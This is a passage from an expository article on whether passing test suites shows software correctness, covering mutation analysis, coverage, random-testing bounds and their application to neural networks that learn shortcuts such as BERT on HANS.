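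Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, look for limits of this kind for rules related to transformers. They imagine a learner that sees the right answer for every string up to a certain length and then picks the simplest rule that fits. They ask how long the strings must be for the learner to get all longer strings right. If it succeeds for every rule up to some level of complexity, no two different rules up to that level can agree on all the strings it saw, so testing on those strings can tell them apart.

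For finite-state machines with n states, strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough. Chen and colleagues also studied C-RASP, a simple programming language that can express any computation a transformer with limited numerical precision can perform. For a restricted class of one-layer C-RASP programs, the required length grows at most with the square of the precision T. For a two-layer class, the bound is T raised to a power that grows with the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from elsewhere in the input. They leave three-layer programs as an open problem. These bounds limit the length of the strings, but the number of strings doubles with each added symbol, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

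Chen and colleagues prove that one can compute a sufficient length from a rule's complexity only if some procedure can decide, for any two rules in the class, whether they are equivalent. No such procedure exists for context-free grammars, which describe nested patterns such as matching brackets. A sufficient length still exists for grammars of each size, since there are only finitely many, but no program can compute one for every size.

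### Adequacy by inference

In 1983, Weyuker proposed another way to judge a test suite, by asking whether someone could work out the mechanism from the tests' inputs and outputs alone. She suggested running a program on the tests, giving the results to a procedure that learns programs from examples, and checking whether it produces an equivalent program. If it does, the tests contain enough information to single out that program, at least for a learner with the same built-in preferences.

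Berg and colleagues call a finite-state machine uniquely inferred from a set of observations if it fits them all and every other machine that fits them has more states. They show that a machine is uniquely inferred from a set of observations exactly when those observations are a complete test suite for it, assuming that the system being tested has no more states than the machine. The five tests for the even-number machine meet this condition. Without the test 11, they would not, because another two-state machine, which accepts only strings without 1s, also accepts ε and 0 and rejects 1 and 10.

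The three-state lookalike fits all five tests, and the learner rejects it only because it selects for fewer states. A learner without that rule could return the lookalike, so the choice of learner matters. The same problem occurs in trained models. The 100 copies of BERT gave different answers on HANS, so the ordinary MNLI pairs that every copy got right are not an adequate test suite relative to those copies.

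Bergadano and Gunetti add that an adequate test suite corresponds to what they call finite identification, in which a learner can establish from a finite number of examples that only one candidate program, or several equivalent ones, remains. This requires the set of candidates to be known beforehand. A tester needs this stronger kind of learner because some learners settle on the right program after enough examples but can never rule out that another example would change their answer.

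Learning a model from tests still requires limiting the alternatives. Berg and colleagues discuss algorithms that build a model of an unknown machine by choosing strings and observing the responses. The number of strings grows only polynomially with the size of the model if something else can check each finished model and supply a counterexample when it is wrong. In practice that check is often a conformance test, where the number of tests again grows exponentially with the number of extra states the machine might have.

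### What random tests can establish

If the tester is willing to accept a small error rate, random tests can give a guarantee without any limit on the number of states. Walkinshaw (2011), in *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications*, applies a standard result from learning theory to testing. Suppose a system gives wrong answers on a share ε of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that it passes n independent random tests from that distribution is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, the tester needs

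n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, n is 2,996. If a system passes that many random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.1%, meaning that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

That calculation is for one system, chosen before the tests. If the tester wants to be confident that no bad system in a set H could have passed, Walkinshaw's formula becomes n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε, where |H| is the number of systems in the set. For 100 candidates, such as the copies of BERT, the number of tests needed rises from about 3,000 to about 7,600. This number grows only with the logarithm of |H|, but |H| can be enormous. In Walkinshaw's example, with three input symbols and tests of up to seven symbols, there are about 10^7,722 possible machines. Even with ε and δ both relaxed to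 0.1, the formula requires 177,810 tests.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. On the twenty-symbol strings that are nearly all 0s, the even-number machine's lookalike has an error rate of 0.096%, so it has about a one in eighteen chance of passing 3,000 such tests. If it passes, the tester will correctly conclude that its error rate on these strings is at most 0.1%. But the lookalike still follows the wrong rule, and it would often be wrong on strings with more 1s. This kind of statistical guarantee limits only how often a system errs on the usual inputs, so a system that uses a shortcut can meet it.

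A very high score can also come from a distribution with few informative inputs. Walkinshaw generated two sets of 42,410 random tests for a simulated client for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. He inferred a model from the first set and checked it on the second, where it was right 99.99% of the time. Only 8 tests in the second set were valid sequences of commands, and the model recognised 5 of them. A model that called every sequence invalid would have scored 99.98%. When Walkinshaw gave valid and invalid sequences equal weight, the score fell to 81%.

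In *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, Fraser and Walkinshaw built a tool that searches for good test sets this way, using one set to infer a model and another to check it. They warn that both sets may miss the same behaviour if only very specific inputs trigger it, so they also require the tests to run all of the program's code. The combination lock is an extreme case, because a random string of 21 symbols has less than a one in two million chance of opening it, and 3,000 such strings would almost certainly all fail.

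### The assumptions behind a passed suite

Every positive result so far depends on an assumption about the system as well as on the tests. Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, argues that testers should write these assumptions down, and that one can't judge a test set without them. His framework, which Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1992) also use, treats a specification as a list of axioms that the program should satisfy. A testing context then has three parts: hypotheses H about the program, a test set T, and an oracle that decides whether each test succeeds. The aim is to choose them so that

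H + success on T ⟺ correctness.

Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets. A tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes almost nothing has to try every possible input. Practical testing falls between these extremes. With the W-method, for example, the tester assumes that the system is deterministic, has at most m states, can be returned to its start state, and behaves in use as it does under test.

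Bernot describes two common hypotheses. He admits they may look unreasonable but says testers already rely on them. Under a regularity hypothesis, if a program is right on all inputs up to a certain size, it is right on larger ones too. Under a uniformity hypothesis, the tester divides the inputs into groups, and if the program is right on one member of a group, it is right on all of them. To test a program that inserts a number into a sorted list, a tester might try only short lists and pick one example for each possible order of the numbers involved.

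One of Bernot's examples shows how easily testers can overlook a hypothesis they are making. A stack stores items and lets one add an item to the top ("push"), remove the top item ("pop") or read it. A tester might check whether two stacks are the same by comparing their heights, then reading and removing their items one by one. Bernot describes a faulty program that passes this check. It reads the top item correctly unless exactly one push has occurred since the last pop, in which case it returns the height of the stack instead. The check only reads and pops, so it never triggers the fault. The check would be sound if the program implemented a real stack, but the tester is trying to find out whether it does.

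Some of these hypotheses are hard to defend for neural networks. A limit on the number of states is often true but too high to be useful. A recurrent network that stores 100 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2^1,600 states, and a test suite that allowed for that many would be too large to run. To get a feasible suite, the tester would have to assume that the network uses only a few of those states, which is close to assuming that it has learned the intended mechanism.

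Vaandrager and Melse assume that all states are close to the ones that the tests reach. This assumption is better suited to a system with many states, but language models have a huge number of possible inputs at each step. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every starting text has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. Testers can treat many texts as one abstract input to make a state-based test manageable, but they then need a uniformity hypothesis about those texts.

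The BERT copies give direct evidence against uniformity. Even the best copy was right on only about two thirds of the HANS pairs with swapped subject and object. Its success on one pair would not have guaranteed success on the next, even though the pairs look like one natural group. There is also evidence against regularity. Chen and colleagues note that transformers trained on short examples seem to fail on longer ones for most of the algorithmic tasks tried so far, although changes to the format or the design sometimes help. A tester can defend either hypothesis for a particular model only with evidence about that model, such as results from many members of each group or from much longer inputs.

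The most defensible assumption is that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. A tester can arrange this by drawing tests at random from real use, and can check later whether that use has changed. The assumption failed for the pneumonia classifier when scans came from new hospitals. Where it holds, the tests support a claim about the error rate, which may be all a user needs, but they don't identify the mechanism.

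To identify the mechanism, a tester can name a small set of alternatives and rule them out one by one. If a model follows either the intended rule or word overlap, a single HANS pair on which the two differ is enough to show which. But the model may not consistently follow either rule. Many of the BERT copies did not, and their scores on such pairs were far from both 0% and 100%. It took many pairs to discover this, because any single answer would have fitted one of the two rules. Testers of conventional software often generate the alternatives from the program, as mutants with one small change each, so that they don't have to think of them themselves.

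## What does a perfect mutation score show?

Mutation analysis starts with a program that passes its test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a > in place of a >=. Testers run the suite on every mutant, and a test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. They then examine the survivors, and if one behaves differently from the original on some input outside the suite, they add that input as a new test.

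A mutant that behaves like the original on every input is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can kill it. For example, the careless leap-year function returns true if year % 4 == 0, where % gives the remainder after division. A mutant that checks year % 4 <= 0 is equivalent because the remainder is never negative. Testers try to exclude equivalent mutants from the mutation score, which is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

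The same function shows how little a perfect score can mean. Tests on the 199 years from 1901 to 2099 kill the other obvious mutants, such as those that replace == with != or 4 with 5. But the function gives the wrong answer for 1900 because it omits the rule for century years, and no small change to this line would add that rule.

A perfect score shows that the test suite catches every mutant it was scored against. To conclude that the program is correct, a tester needs two further assumptions, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues tried to make precise in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). The competent programmer hypothesis is that someone who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to correct. The coupling effect is that tests which catch all the simple faults usually catch the complex ones too, so mutants with a single change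 are enough.

Suppose a program P is wrong and one of its mutants, Q, is correct. Any test that kills Q makes P and Q give different outputs. Q's output is right, so P's is wrong, and a tester with a reliable oracle will notice. So if P passes a suite that kills all its non-equivalent mutants, either P is correct or none of its mutants is. The competent programmer hypothesis is that if P is wrong, a correct program is only a few small changes away. The coupling effect extends the argument to cases where that program is more than one change away.

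### Mutating the specification or the system

This argument is about mutants of the program being tested. A tester with a precise specification could mutate the specification instead, but the result can be quite different, as the even-number machine shows.

The intended machine has two states, A, which accepts, and B, which rejects. The suite has five tests: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. An edit either sends one transition to a different state or switches one state between accepting and rejecting. The machine has two states and four transitions, each with one other possible target, so there are six one-edit mutants. The suite kills them all. For example, the mutant that stays in B on a 1, instead of returning to A, wrongly rejects 11.

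The lookalike, which accepts every string except those with exactly one 1, still passes all five tests. It has a third state, C, which it enters on the second 1 and never leaves. Every one-edit mutant of the intended machine has two states, so killing them all doesn't show that the tests would catch a machine with three.

Suppose the tester mutates the lookalike. It has three states and six transitions, each with two other possible targets, so it has 15 one-edit mutants. The same five tests kill only nine of them. The table shows the six survivors.

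| Edit to the lookalike | Shortest test that kills the mutant | Lookalike's verdict on that test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 leads from A to C | 01 | right |
| 1 leads from B to A | 111 | wrong |
| 0 leads from C to A | 1101 | wrong |
| 0 leads from C to B | 110 | right |
| 1 leads from C to A | 1111 | right |
| 1 leads from C to B | 111 | wrong |

Two of these survivors compute the intended rule. In one, the second 1 leads back to A, so the machine never enters C. In the other, the third 1 leads from C to B, and the machine then alternates between B and C. The lookalike is wrong on every input that kills either survivor, so a tester who kills one will find the lookalike's fault. The test 1101 also exposes this fault, although the mutant it kills is also incorrect.

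The tester therefore learns more from mutating the system than from mutating the specification, provided that the right rule is only a small edit away from the system. Even for the 22-state combination lock, a tester who can see the states and transitions needs to consider only 946 one-edit mutants instead of trying about two million sequences. One of these mutants redirects the last step of the lock, which repairs the machine. It survives any suite that lacks the secret sequence, and the tester can find that sequence by tracing the path to the edited transition. But this is no longer a purely behavioural test, because the tester has to be able to read and edit the machine.

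The coupling effect can also fail in this example. The tests 0, 10 and 11 kill all six mutants of the intended machine, but one wrong two-state machine passes them. It starts in a rejecting state, moves to an accepting state on any symbol, stays there on a 1 and returns to the rejecting state on a 0, so it wrongly accepts the string 1. This machine is five edits away from the intended one, so a tester who relied on the competent programmer hypothesis would not expect it.

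### When mutants are provably enough

Budd and colleagues asked when killing simple mutants guarantees that a suite also rules out everything else in a larger set of alternatives. Their first theorem shows that, for ordinary programming languages, no automatic method can always produce such a suite. Such a method would also decide whether any program in the set is equivalent to the original, which is impossible, as with Howden's result. For the same reason, no tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, and testers often have to examine survivors by hand. Budd and colleagues concluded that the set of alternatives has to be chosen carefully, and they looked for sets where killing simple mutants is enough.

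One of these is the decision table, which businesses use to set out rules. A table lists yes-or-no conditions and actions. Each rule gives a yes, a no or a "don't care" for every condition, and names the actions to take when an input fits. Budd and colleagues assumed that the rules cover every input without overlapping, that at least one input fits each rule, that no two rules prescribe the same actions, and that one can decide whether two tables are equivalent. A mutant changes a single "don't care" to a yes or a no.

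They proved that if a suite uses every rule and kills every non-equivalent mutant, it also separates the table from every other non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions that meets the same assumptions. With n conditions and m rules there are at most 2nm mutants, so 400 tests are enough for a table with 20 conditions and 10 rules, which has more than a million possible inputs.

The proof requires that the actions identify which rule applied. If a rule ignores a condition and the suite kills both mutants of that entry, the suite includes one input that fits the rule with a yes for the condition and another that fits it with a no. A rival table that passes the suite takes the same actions on both inputs. Only one of its rules prescribes those actions, so that rule must ignore the condition too. Each rule in the rival therefore covers at least as many inputs as its counterpart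 in the original. Since the original's rules already cover every input and the rival's can't overlap, the two tables are equivalent.

Without distinct actions, the guarantee disappears. Budd and colleagues give two tables with four conditions each. The first chooses its action by whether conditions 1 and 3 have different answers, and the second by whether conditions 2 and 4 do. Each table has four rules but only two possible results, so pairs of rules share the same actions. Writing Y for yes and N for no, the suite is

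NNYY, NYYN, YYNN, YNNY, NNNN, NYNY, YYYY, YNYN.

Each of the four rules in the first table ignores two conditions, which gives 16 mutants. The suite kills all 16. For example, the rule for N on condition 1 and Y on condition 3 applies to NNYY and NYYN. Changing either of its "don't care" entries leaves one of those two inputs without a rule.

The second table gives the right result on all eight tests but differs from the first on every other input. For example, they differ on NNYN, where conditions 1 and 3 have different answers and conditions 2 and 4 have the same answer. If the designers intended the second table but built the first, the tests would have a perfect mutation score and the system would pass them all, but it would be wrong on every untested input. Budd and colleagues did not know of any method that could show correctness in such cases except trying all the inputs.

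The same is true of most classifiers, which have many possible reasons for an answer but only a few labels. The answer "entailment" doesn't show whether a model compared the meanings of the two sentences or just their words.

Richer outputs make testing much easier. Budd and colleagues also considered simple LISP programs that only take apart a nested list and rearrange some of the pieces. If every item in the input is different and the program gives a result, a single test is enough to tell it from all others of its kind (leaving out those that do needless work), because the output shows where each piece came from.

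### Mutants and real faults in ordinary software

For most programs nobody can prove a theorem like this, so the case for mutation analysis depends on experience. Budd and colleagues describe a Fortran program that counts how many numbers fall into each of several intervals. Earlier researchers had planted an error that made it use the upper limit of the data as the number of intervals. One unrelated mutant, in a different line, compared a number with 1 instead of with that upper limit. To kill it, the tester needed data with an upper limit below 1. With such data, the planted error set the number of intervals to zero or less and the program tried to write outside its table, so a test meant to kill the mutant exposed the planted error.

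The best-known study of whether this happens regularly is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014). They collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared developers' test suites with and without a test that exposed it. Of the faults, 73% were coupled to the usual kinds of mutant, 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds, and 17% were not coupled to mutants at all. So even a suite that killed every mutant could miss many real faults. Suites that killed more mutants also tended to find more real faults, and this relationship was stronger than the one for the share of statements that the tests ran.

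Just and colleagues made their mutants from the repaired programs, which corresponds to mutating the intended machine. A tester usually has only the program that may be faulty. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how often killing a faulty program's mutants would reveal its fault, and the argument from the competent programmer depends on that rate.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had not accounted for test suite size. A larger suite usually kills more mutants and finds more faults simply because it has more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, using real faults in large C and Java programs, mutation score correlated only weakly with fault detection. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise to the score. But the suites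 with the highest scores still found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) found a higher proportion of useful mutants with a different measure that accounts for how many tests fail and why. Of 32,002 mutants, about 10% were strongly coupled to one of 144 real faults, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. The proportion depends on how strict the definition is, but by either measure most mutants don't resemble the faults that programmers make. Surviving mutants are a good guide to which tests to add, but the score is a poor measure of how many faults remain.

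### Mutating a neural network

A tester can mutate a neural network after training, for example by adding noise to some of its weights, switching off a neuron or removing a layer. The tester can also change the training data or the training program, typically by mislabelling some examples, deleting part of the data or lowering the learning rate, and then train a new network. Each mutant of this second kind requires a full training run, or several if the tester wants to account for random variation between runs.

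It is harder to tell when a test has killed such a mutant. In an ordinary program, any change in the output is due to the edit. But retraining a network changes some of its answers even without an edit, as the ResNet-50 copies showed. If a single changed answer counted as a kill, almost any test set would kill an unedited, retrained copy.

One widely known tool, DeepCrime, therefore trains the original and the mutant several times each, and counts the mutant as killed if their average accuracies differ by a statistically significant amount. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, found that adding tests can make a killed mutant count as surviving, because tests on which the two do equally well dilute the difference. They trained 20 copies of a network that reads handwritten digits and 20 copies of a mutant with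 a changed batch size (the number of examples processed at once during training). In four cases, 800 test images killed the mutant but 900 did not.

Their solution is to test each input separately. If 17 of the 20 originals and 11 of the 20 mutants get an input right, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.082, so the input doesn't count as killing the mutant. If 18 of the originals get it right, the p-value is 0.031 and the input does count. One such input is enough to kill a mutant, so adding more tests can never undo a kill. However, in a test set with thousands of inputs, some will probably pass the threshold by chance even if the mutation had no effect. Kim and colleagues let testers reduce this problem by requiring more than one killing input, but they leave the number to the tester.

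Even with a good definition of a kill, the two assumptions may not make sense for a trained model. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, compare training to writing the tests first and then revising a program until it passes enough of them. On this view, the training examples are the tests, the trained network is the program, and the "programmer" is largely an automatic optimisation procedure. They argue that mislabelling a training example changes the tests rather than the program, so it isn't mutation in the usual sense. Editing the trained network does count as mutation in that sense, but some of the edits are unrealistic, since the optimiser would never duplicate a layer halfway through training.

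Panichella and Liem claim that the assumptions "do not trivially translate" to machine learning, not that they are false there. Nobody can say whether a model is already close to the correct one, because a model can score highly on tests and still behave in ways its designers did not intend. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Retraining a network on the same data, without any mutation, can alter it a great deal, while changing one weight may have no visible effect.

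Some evidence suggests that a model using a shortcut is not close to one that follows the right rule. The good and bad BERT copies lay in separate valleys of low loss, and moving between them means changing many weights together. Mutants that each differ from a bad copy by a little noise or one missing neuron are therefore unlikely to include a good copy, let alone a model that follows the intended rule. A suite could kill all of these mutants without ever being run on a model that follows the intended rule. Retrained mutants are more likely to end up in a different valley, because training can change many weights together.

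### How realistic are these mutants?

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared both kinds of mutant with 86 real faults from four public collections. Nineteen were problems with the training data, such as missing or duplicated entries, and 67 were mistakes in training programs, such as an unsuitable loss function. The researchers made mutants from the repaired version of each faulty model, using DeepCrime, which retrains, and DeepMutation++, which edits the trained network. They trained each original model, faulty model and retrained mutant five times.

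For each test input t, they calculated a killing probability, which is the share of the five comparisons in which the original was right and the altered model was wrong. Write M(t) for the mutant's killing probability and F(t) for the faulty model's. They then used two measures:

- coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)
- similarity = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Suppose a mutant has killing probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on three inputs, and the faulty model has 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The smaller values for each input add up to 0.6, the larger values to 1.8, and the mutant's values to 1.0. Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's total that also reveals the fault, which is 0.6 divided by 1.0, or 0.6. Similarity is 0.6 divided by 1.8, or about 0.33. It is lower because the fault also shows on the third input, where the mutant behaves normally.

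The retrained mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, counting ties in their favour. Most kinds of retrained mutant had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, while the best kinds of edited mutant reached about 0.5. Similarity was low for both, at about 0.15 to 0.25 for the retrained mutants and below 0.20 for the edited ones. A typical mutant therefore fails on quite different inputs from the fault it is supposed to represent. Earlier studies cited by Ahmed and colleagues found that retrained mutants take about 60 to 150 times as long to produce as edited ones.

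Part of the advantage of retrained mutants may come from retraining itself. The faulty models and the retrained mutants went through a new training run, but the edited mutants did not. A new run can change a model's answers to borderline inputs, whatever the fault is.

The models in the study were also fairly small classifiers, with 3 to 29 layers, and the faults were mistakes in code or data that developers could reproduce and repair. A model can learn a shortcut even when the code runs as intended and every label is right. The study shows that retrained mutants resemble developers' errors more than edited ones do, but not that either kind resembles a model that has learned the wrong rule. The 19 data faults are closest to that case, and their results were worse, with lower coupling and no similarity above 0.4.

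For several of the faults, the mutants could not reveal anything because the test data were so easy that the original and almost all the mutants got everything right. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking for this before making any mutants.

### Mutating the intent, or what a judge sees

A shortcut may be far from the intended rule in weights or code but close to it in words. The careless leap-year function, for example, follows the stated rule without the part about century years. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) generates mutants by changing a program's plain-language description. BERT replaces one word at a time, and GPT-3.5 writes a program for each altered description. One description asked for the values at even positions in a list to be sorted. Changing "even" to "odd" produced a program that sorted the values at odd positions.

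Hamidi and colleagues compared intent mutants of 29 small Java programs with code mutants, which are made by replacing single words or symbols in the code. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. The code mutants did not subsume 55% of the intent mutants, so tests that kill all the code mutants can miss changes of intent. Hamidi and colleagues also pooled the mutants from all their methods and kept those that no other mutant subsumed. Tests chosen to kill all the intent mutants killed 82% of this set, and tests chosen to kill all the code mutants killed 77%. The difference is small, and neither group of tests could replace the other.

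These were ordinary programs, but one could also use altered intents to test a learned model. The tester would write slightly wrong versions of the intended rule, turn each into a program or a trained model, and check whether the test suite rules it out. This method still alters the specification, so it can only catch misreadings of the task. It would miss a network that identifies pneumonia by recognising the hospital, because that shortcut doesn't come from misreading the description.

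Mutation can also test the oracle. Developers now often use a language model as a judge when no single answer is correct, and then need to know whether the judge would notice a bad answer. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, planted defects in diagrams that represent written descriptions of software systems. They made 547 defective diagrams using 11 kinds of change, such as deleting a class (a type of object in the system) or adding one from an unrelated subject. Six judges (three language models with two prompts each) listed the problems they found in each diagram. A mutant counted as killed if any listed problem matched the planted defect closely enough.

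Overall, the judges caught 82.4% of the defects. They caught 97.8% of the attributes that came from an unrelated subject but only 62.3% of the missing attributes. An average over all kinds of defect can hide a weakness like this, and planting more of the easy defects raises the average.

A judge that listed every conceivable problem would kill every mutant, so a high kill rate can also come from reporting too many problems. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex caught similar shares of the planted defects (86.6% and 87.1%), but human experts accepted only 35.5% of the problems that GPT-5 mini listed for unaltered diagrams, compared with 63.7% of Codex's. Conventional mutation analysis avoids this because the original program has to pass all the tests first. An evaluation that uses an AI judge needs a similar check on answers that are known to be good.

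The simplest mutant replaces part of a system with a fixed answer. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) did this to one stage of a multi-stage AI filter and found that the stage's verdicts could change at most 152 of 25,000 decisions. The system's overall score therefore gave almost no information about how good that stage was.

### Models trained on a known shortcut

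If ordinary mutants of a network are too close to the original to represent a shortcut, a tester could deliberately train models to use one and treat them as mutants. For the word-overlap shortcut, the tester could delete the 241 MNLI training pairs that go against it and train a new model on the rest, which would all still be correctly labelled.

The ordinary held-out test would probably not kill this mutant, because the test contains too few pairs on which the shortcut fails. If the mutant survives, good results on this test are no evidence against a system's reliance on word overlap. A test with many pairs like those in HANS could kill the mutant, and the tester would learn this without waiting for a real system to fail.

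A mutant usually counts as killed when its answers differ from those of the system being tested. That definition can mislead here, because the system may already use the shortcut. Many of the BERT copies relied heavily on word overlap, so a mutant trained to do the same might give nearly the same answers as one of them, even on HANS, and survive a very good suite. A more useful criterion is whether the shortcut model would pass the suite when a reliable oracle judges its answers. If it would, another system's pass doesn't rule out that the system uses the same shortcut.

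The tester also has to check that the mutant uses the intended shortcut. Deleting 241 examples makes word overlap a perfect guide wherever it applies, but the model may still learn another regularity in the data if that is easier. Checking this requires inputs that distinguish the shortcut from the other possibilities, and a tester who already has such inputs could add them to the suite instead of making mutants. Mutants are still worth making to evaluate an existing benchmark or to decide how high to set the pass mark. A hand-written rule that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap is easier to make and certain to use the shortcut, but it is cruder than a trained model, which may combine the shortcut with a partly correct rule. The BERT copies often fell between the two extremes, so a suite should be able to reject such mixtures too.

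There is also little reason to expect a coupling effect between shortcuts. A suite that tests for word overlap only with swapped sentences, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", would kill a model that relies on word overlap alone. But a model that answers "entailment" only when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise would get all these pairs right, since the swapped sentence is not part of the original. The better BERT copies tended to use this shortcut. To catch it, the suite needs a different kind of pair, such as the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The artist slept".

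## Is it evidence that the tests exercised every part of the system?

A simpler check than mutation analysis is to record which parts of a program the tests run. The share they run is called coverage. Statement coverage counts the program's executable statements. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of its decisions, so it is complete only if every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once. Path coverage counts the routes through the program from start to finish, and covering them all is often impossible because a loop can create an unlimited number of routes.

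### Five tests and a wrong threshold

Fraser and Walkinshaw give an example of a faulty program that passes a suite with full coverage of all these kinds. The program calculates a person's body mass index (BMI) from their weight and height, then compares it with four thresholds in turn. A BMI below 18.5 is "underweight". The next threshold, for "normal", should be 25, but the programmer wrote 21. Below 30 is "overweight", below 40 is "obese", and anything else is "very obese".

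| Height (m) | Weight (kg) | BMI | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 70 | 17.5 | underweight |
| 1.9 | 75 | 20.8 | normal |
| 1.8 | 85 | 26.2 | overweight |
| 1.7 | 90 | 31.1 | obese |
| 1.6 | 110 | 43.0 | very obese |

All five answers are right. The program has five paths and each test takes a different one, so the tests run every statement, branch and path. But no test uses a BMI between 21 and 25, where the program is wrong. For example, someone who is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms has a BMI of 23.1, and the program classifies them as overweight.

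Any threshold between about 20.8 and 26.2, such as 22, 24 or 26, gives the same five answers, so the tests would still pass. If the set of alternatives contains every program of this form with a different threshold, the suite is far from adequate, although its coverage is perfect. Fraser and Walkinshaw add that a suite covering 75% of a program's branches could explore as little as 5% of its behaviour.

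Coverage helps even less when the fault is an omission. The careless leap-year function is a single line. One test runs all of it, and two tests, such as 2023 and 2024, produce both possible outcomes. But a coverage tool can't report that the rule for century years went untested, because that rule isn't in the code.

### Transitions that the tests never take

Coverage is more useful for the two small machines. The five test strings (the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11) exercise all four transitions of the even-number machine, but only four of the lookalike's six. They miss the two transitions out of its third state, C, because 11 ends there and no test continues from it.

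A tester can't see this gap from the verdicts alone, but one who can look inside the lookalike will notice at once that the suite provides no evidence about what happens after C. The obvious fix is to add 110 and 111, and the lookalike fails on 111.

But a test can fill the gap without finding the fault. The string 11011 also takes both missing transitions, and the lookalike correctly accepts it because the string contains four 1s. The original five strings plus 11011 therefore cover every state and transition of the lookalike, and the lookalike still passes.

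Low coverage shows where evidence is lacking, because test results can't show whether a part of the system works if no test runs it. Full coverage shows only that each part ran at least once, and the tests may not have included the inputs that make it fail.

### Does higher coverage mean finding more faults?

Coverage could still be a good rough guide if suites with higher coverage usually found more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from each program's own tests, with 1,000 of each size and 31,000 in all. They measured statement coverage, branch coverage and a stricter kind that requires every combination of the conditions within a decision. They used mutants as a stand-in for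 faults.

As with mutation scores, part of the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed was due to suite size. Across suites of all sizes, the rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the program and the kind of coverage. Among suites of the same size, it was always lower. For one program it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, and for another from about 0.85 to almost zero. The stricter kinds of coverage did no better than counting the statements the tests ran.

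Inozemtseva and Holmes also looked at only the mutants in code that a suite ran, and calculated the share it killed. Among suites of the same size, this share generally had only a low correlation with coverage. So a suite with higher coverage reaches more mutants, but it doesn't necessarily test the code it reaches any more thoroughly. They recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, not as a target.

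At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce disputed both the result and the method in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which compared test suites from many projects. They argued that developers usually have one suite to evaluate, not many to choose between. Across projects, statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than other kinds of coverage.

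Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding test set size fixed is misleading. Developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding one fixed necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other.

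They also found a problem in studies that record only whether a suite finds one particular fault, as Papadakis and colleagues did for mutation scores. In one case, 23 of 6,068 available tests exposed the fault, so a random tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of including at least one. When nearly every suite succeeds, even a perfect measure can't correlate strongly with success. In this case the highest possible correlation was about 0.56. This objection doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who recorded what share of many mutants each suite killed.

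Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults in Java programs. They picked developers' tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it ran some new code. The resulting suites found the faults more often than equally large random suites, and at least as often as suites chosen to kill mutants. Once no new code was left to run, choosing tests that killed further mutants still helped. These results fit the earlier ones, because coverage can be a good way to choose the next test even if it's a poor way to rank finished suites of the same size.

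### Comparing tests with documentation

A tester needs a description of what a program should do to find out whether a test suite misses any of it. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, used the documentation of ten popular Java libraries. A language model read the documentation and code of 8,922 methods, the named units that make up a Java program, and listed the behaviours a user would expect from each. It listed 20,729 behaviours, and the researchers estimate that 93% were valid. The model then checked which of them the existing tests verified.

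According to its documentation, one of the methods returns the same empty array every time. The developers' single test for it ran all of its code but checked only that the array was empty. If someone changed the method to create a new array on each call, the test would still pass.

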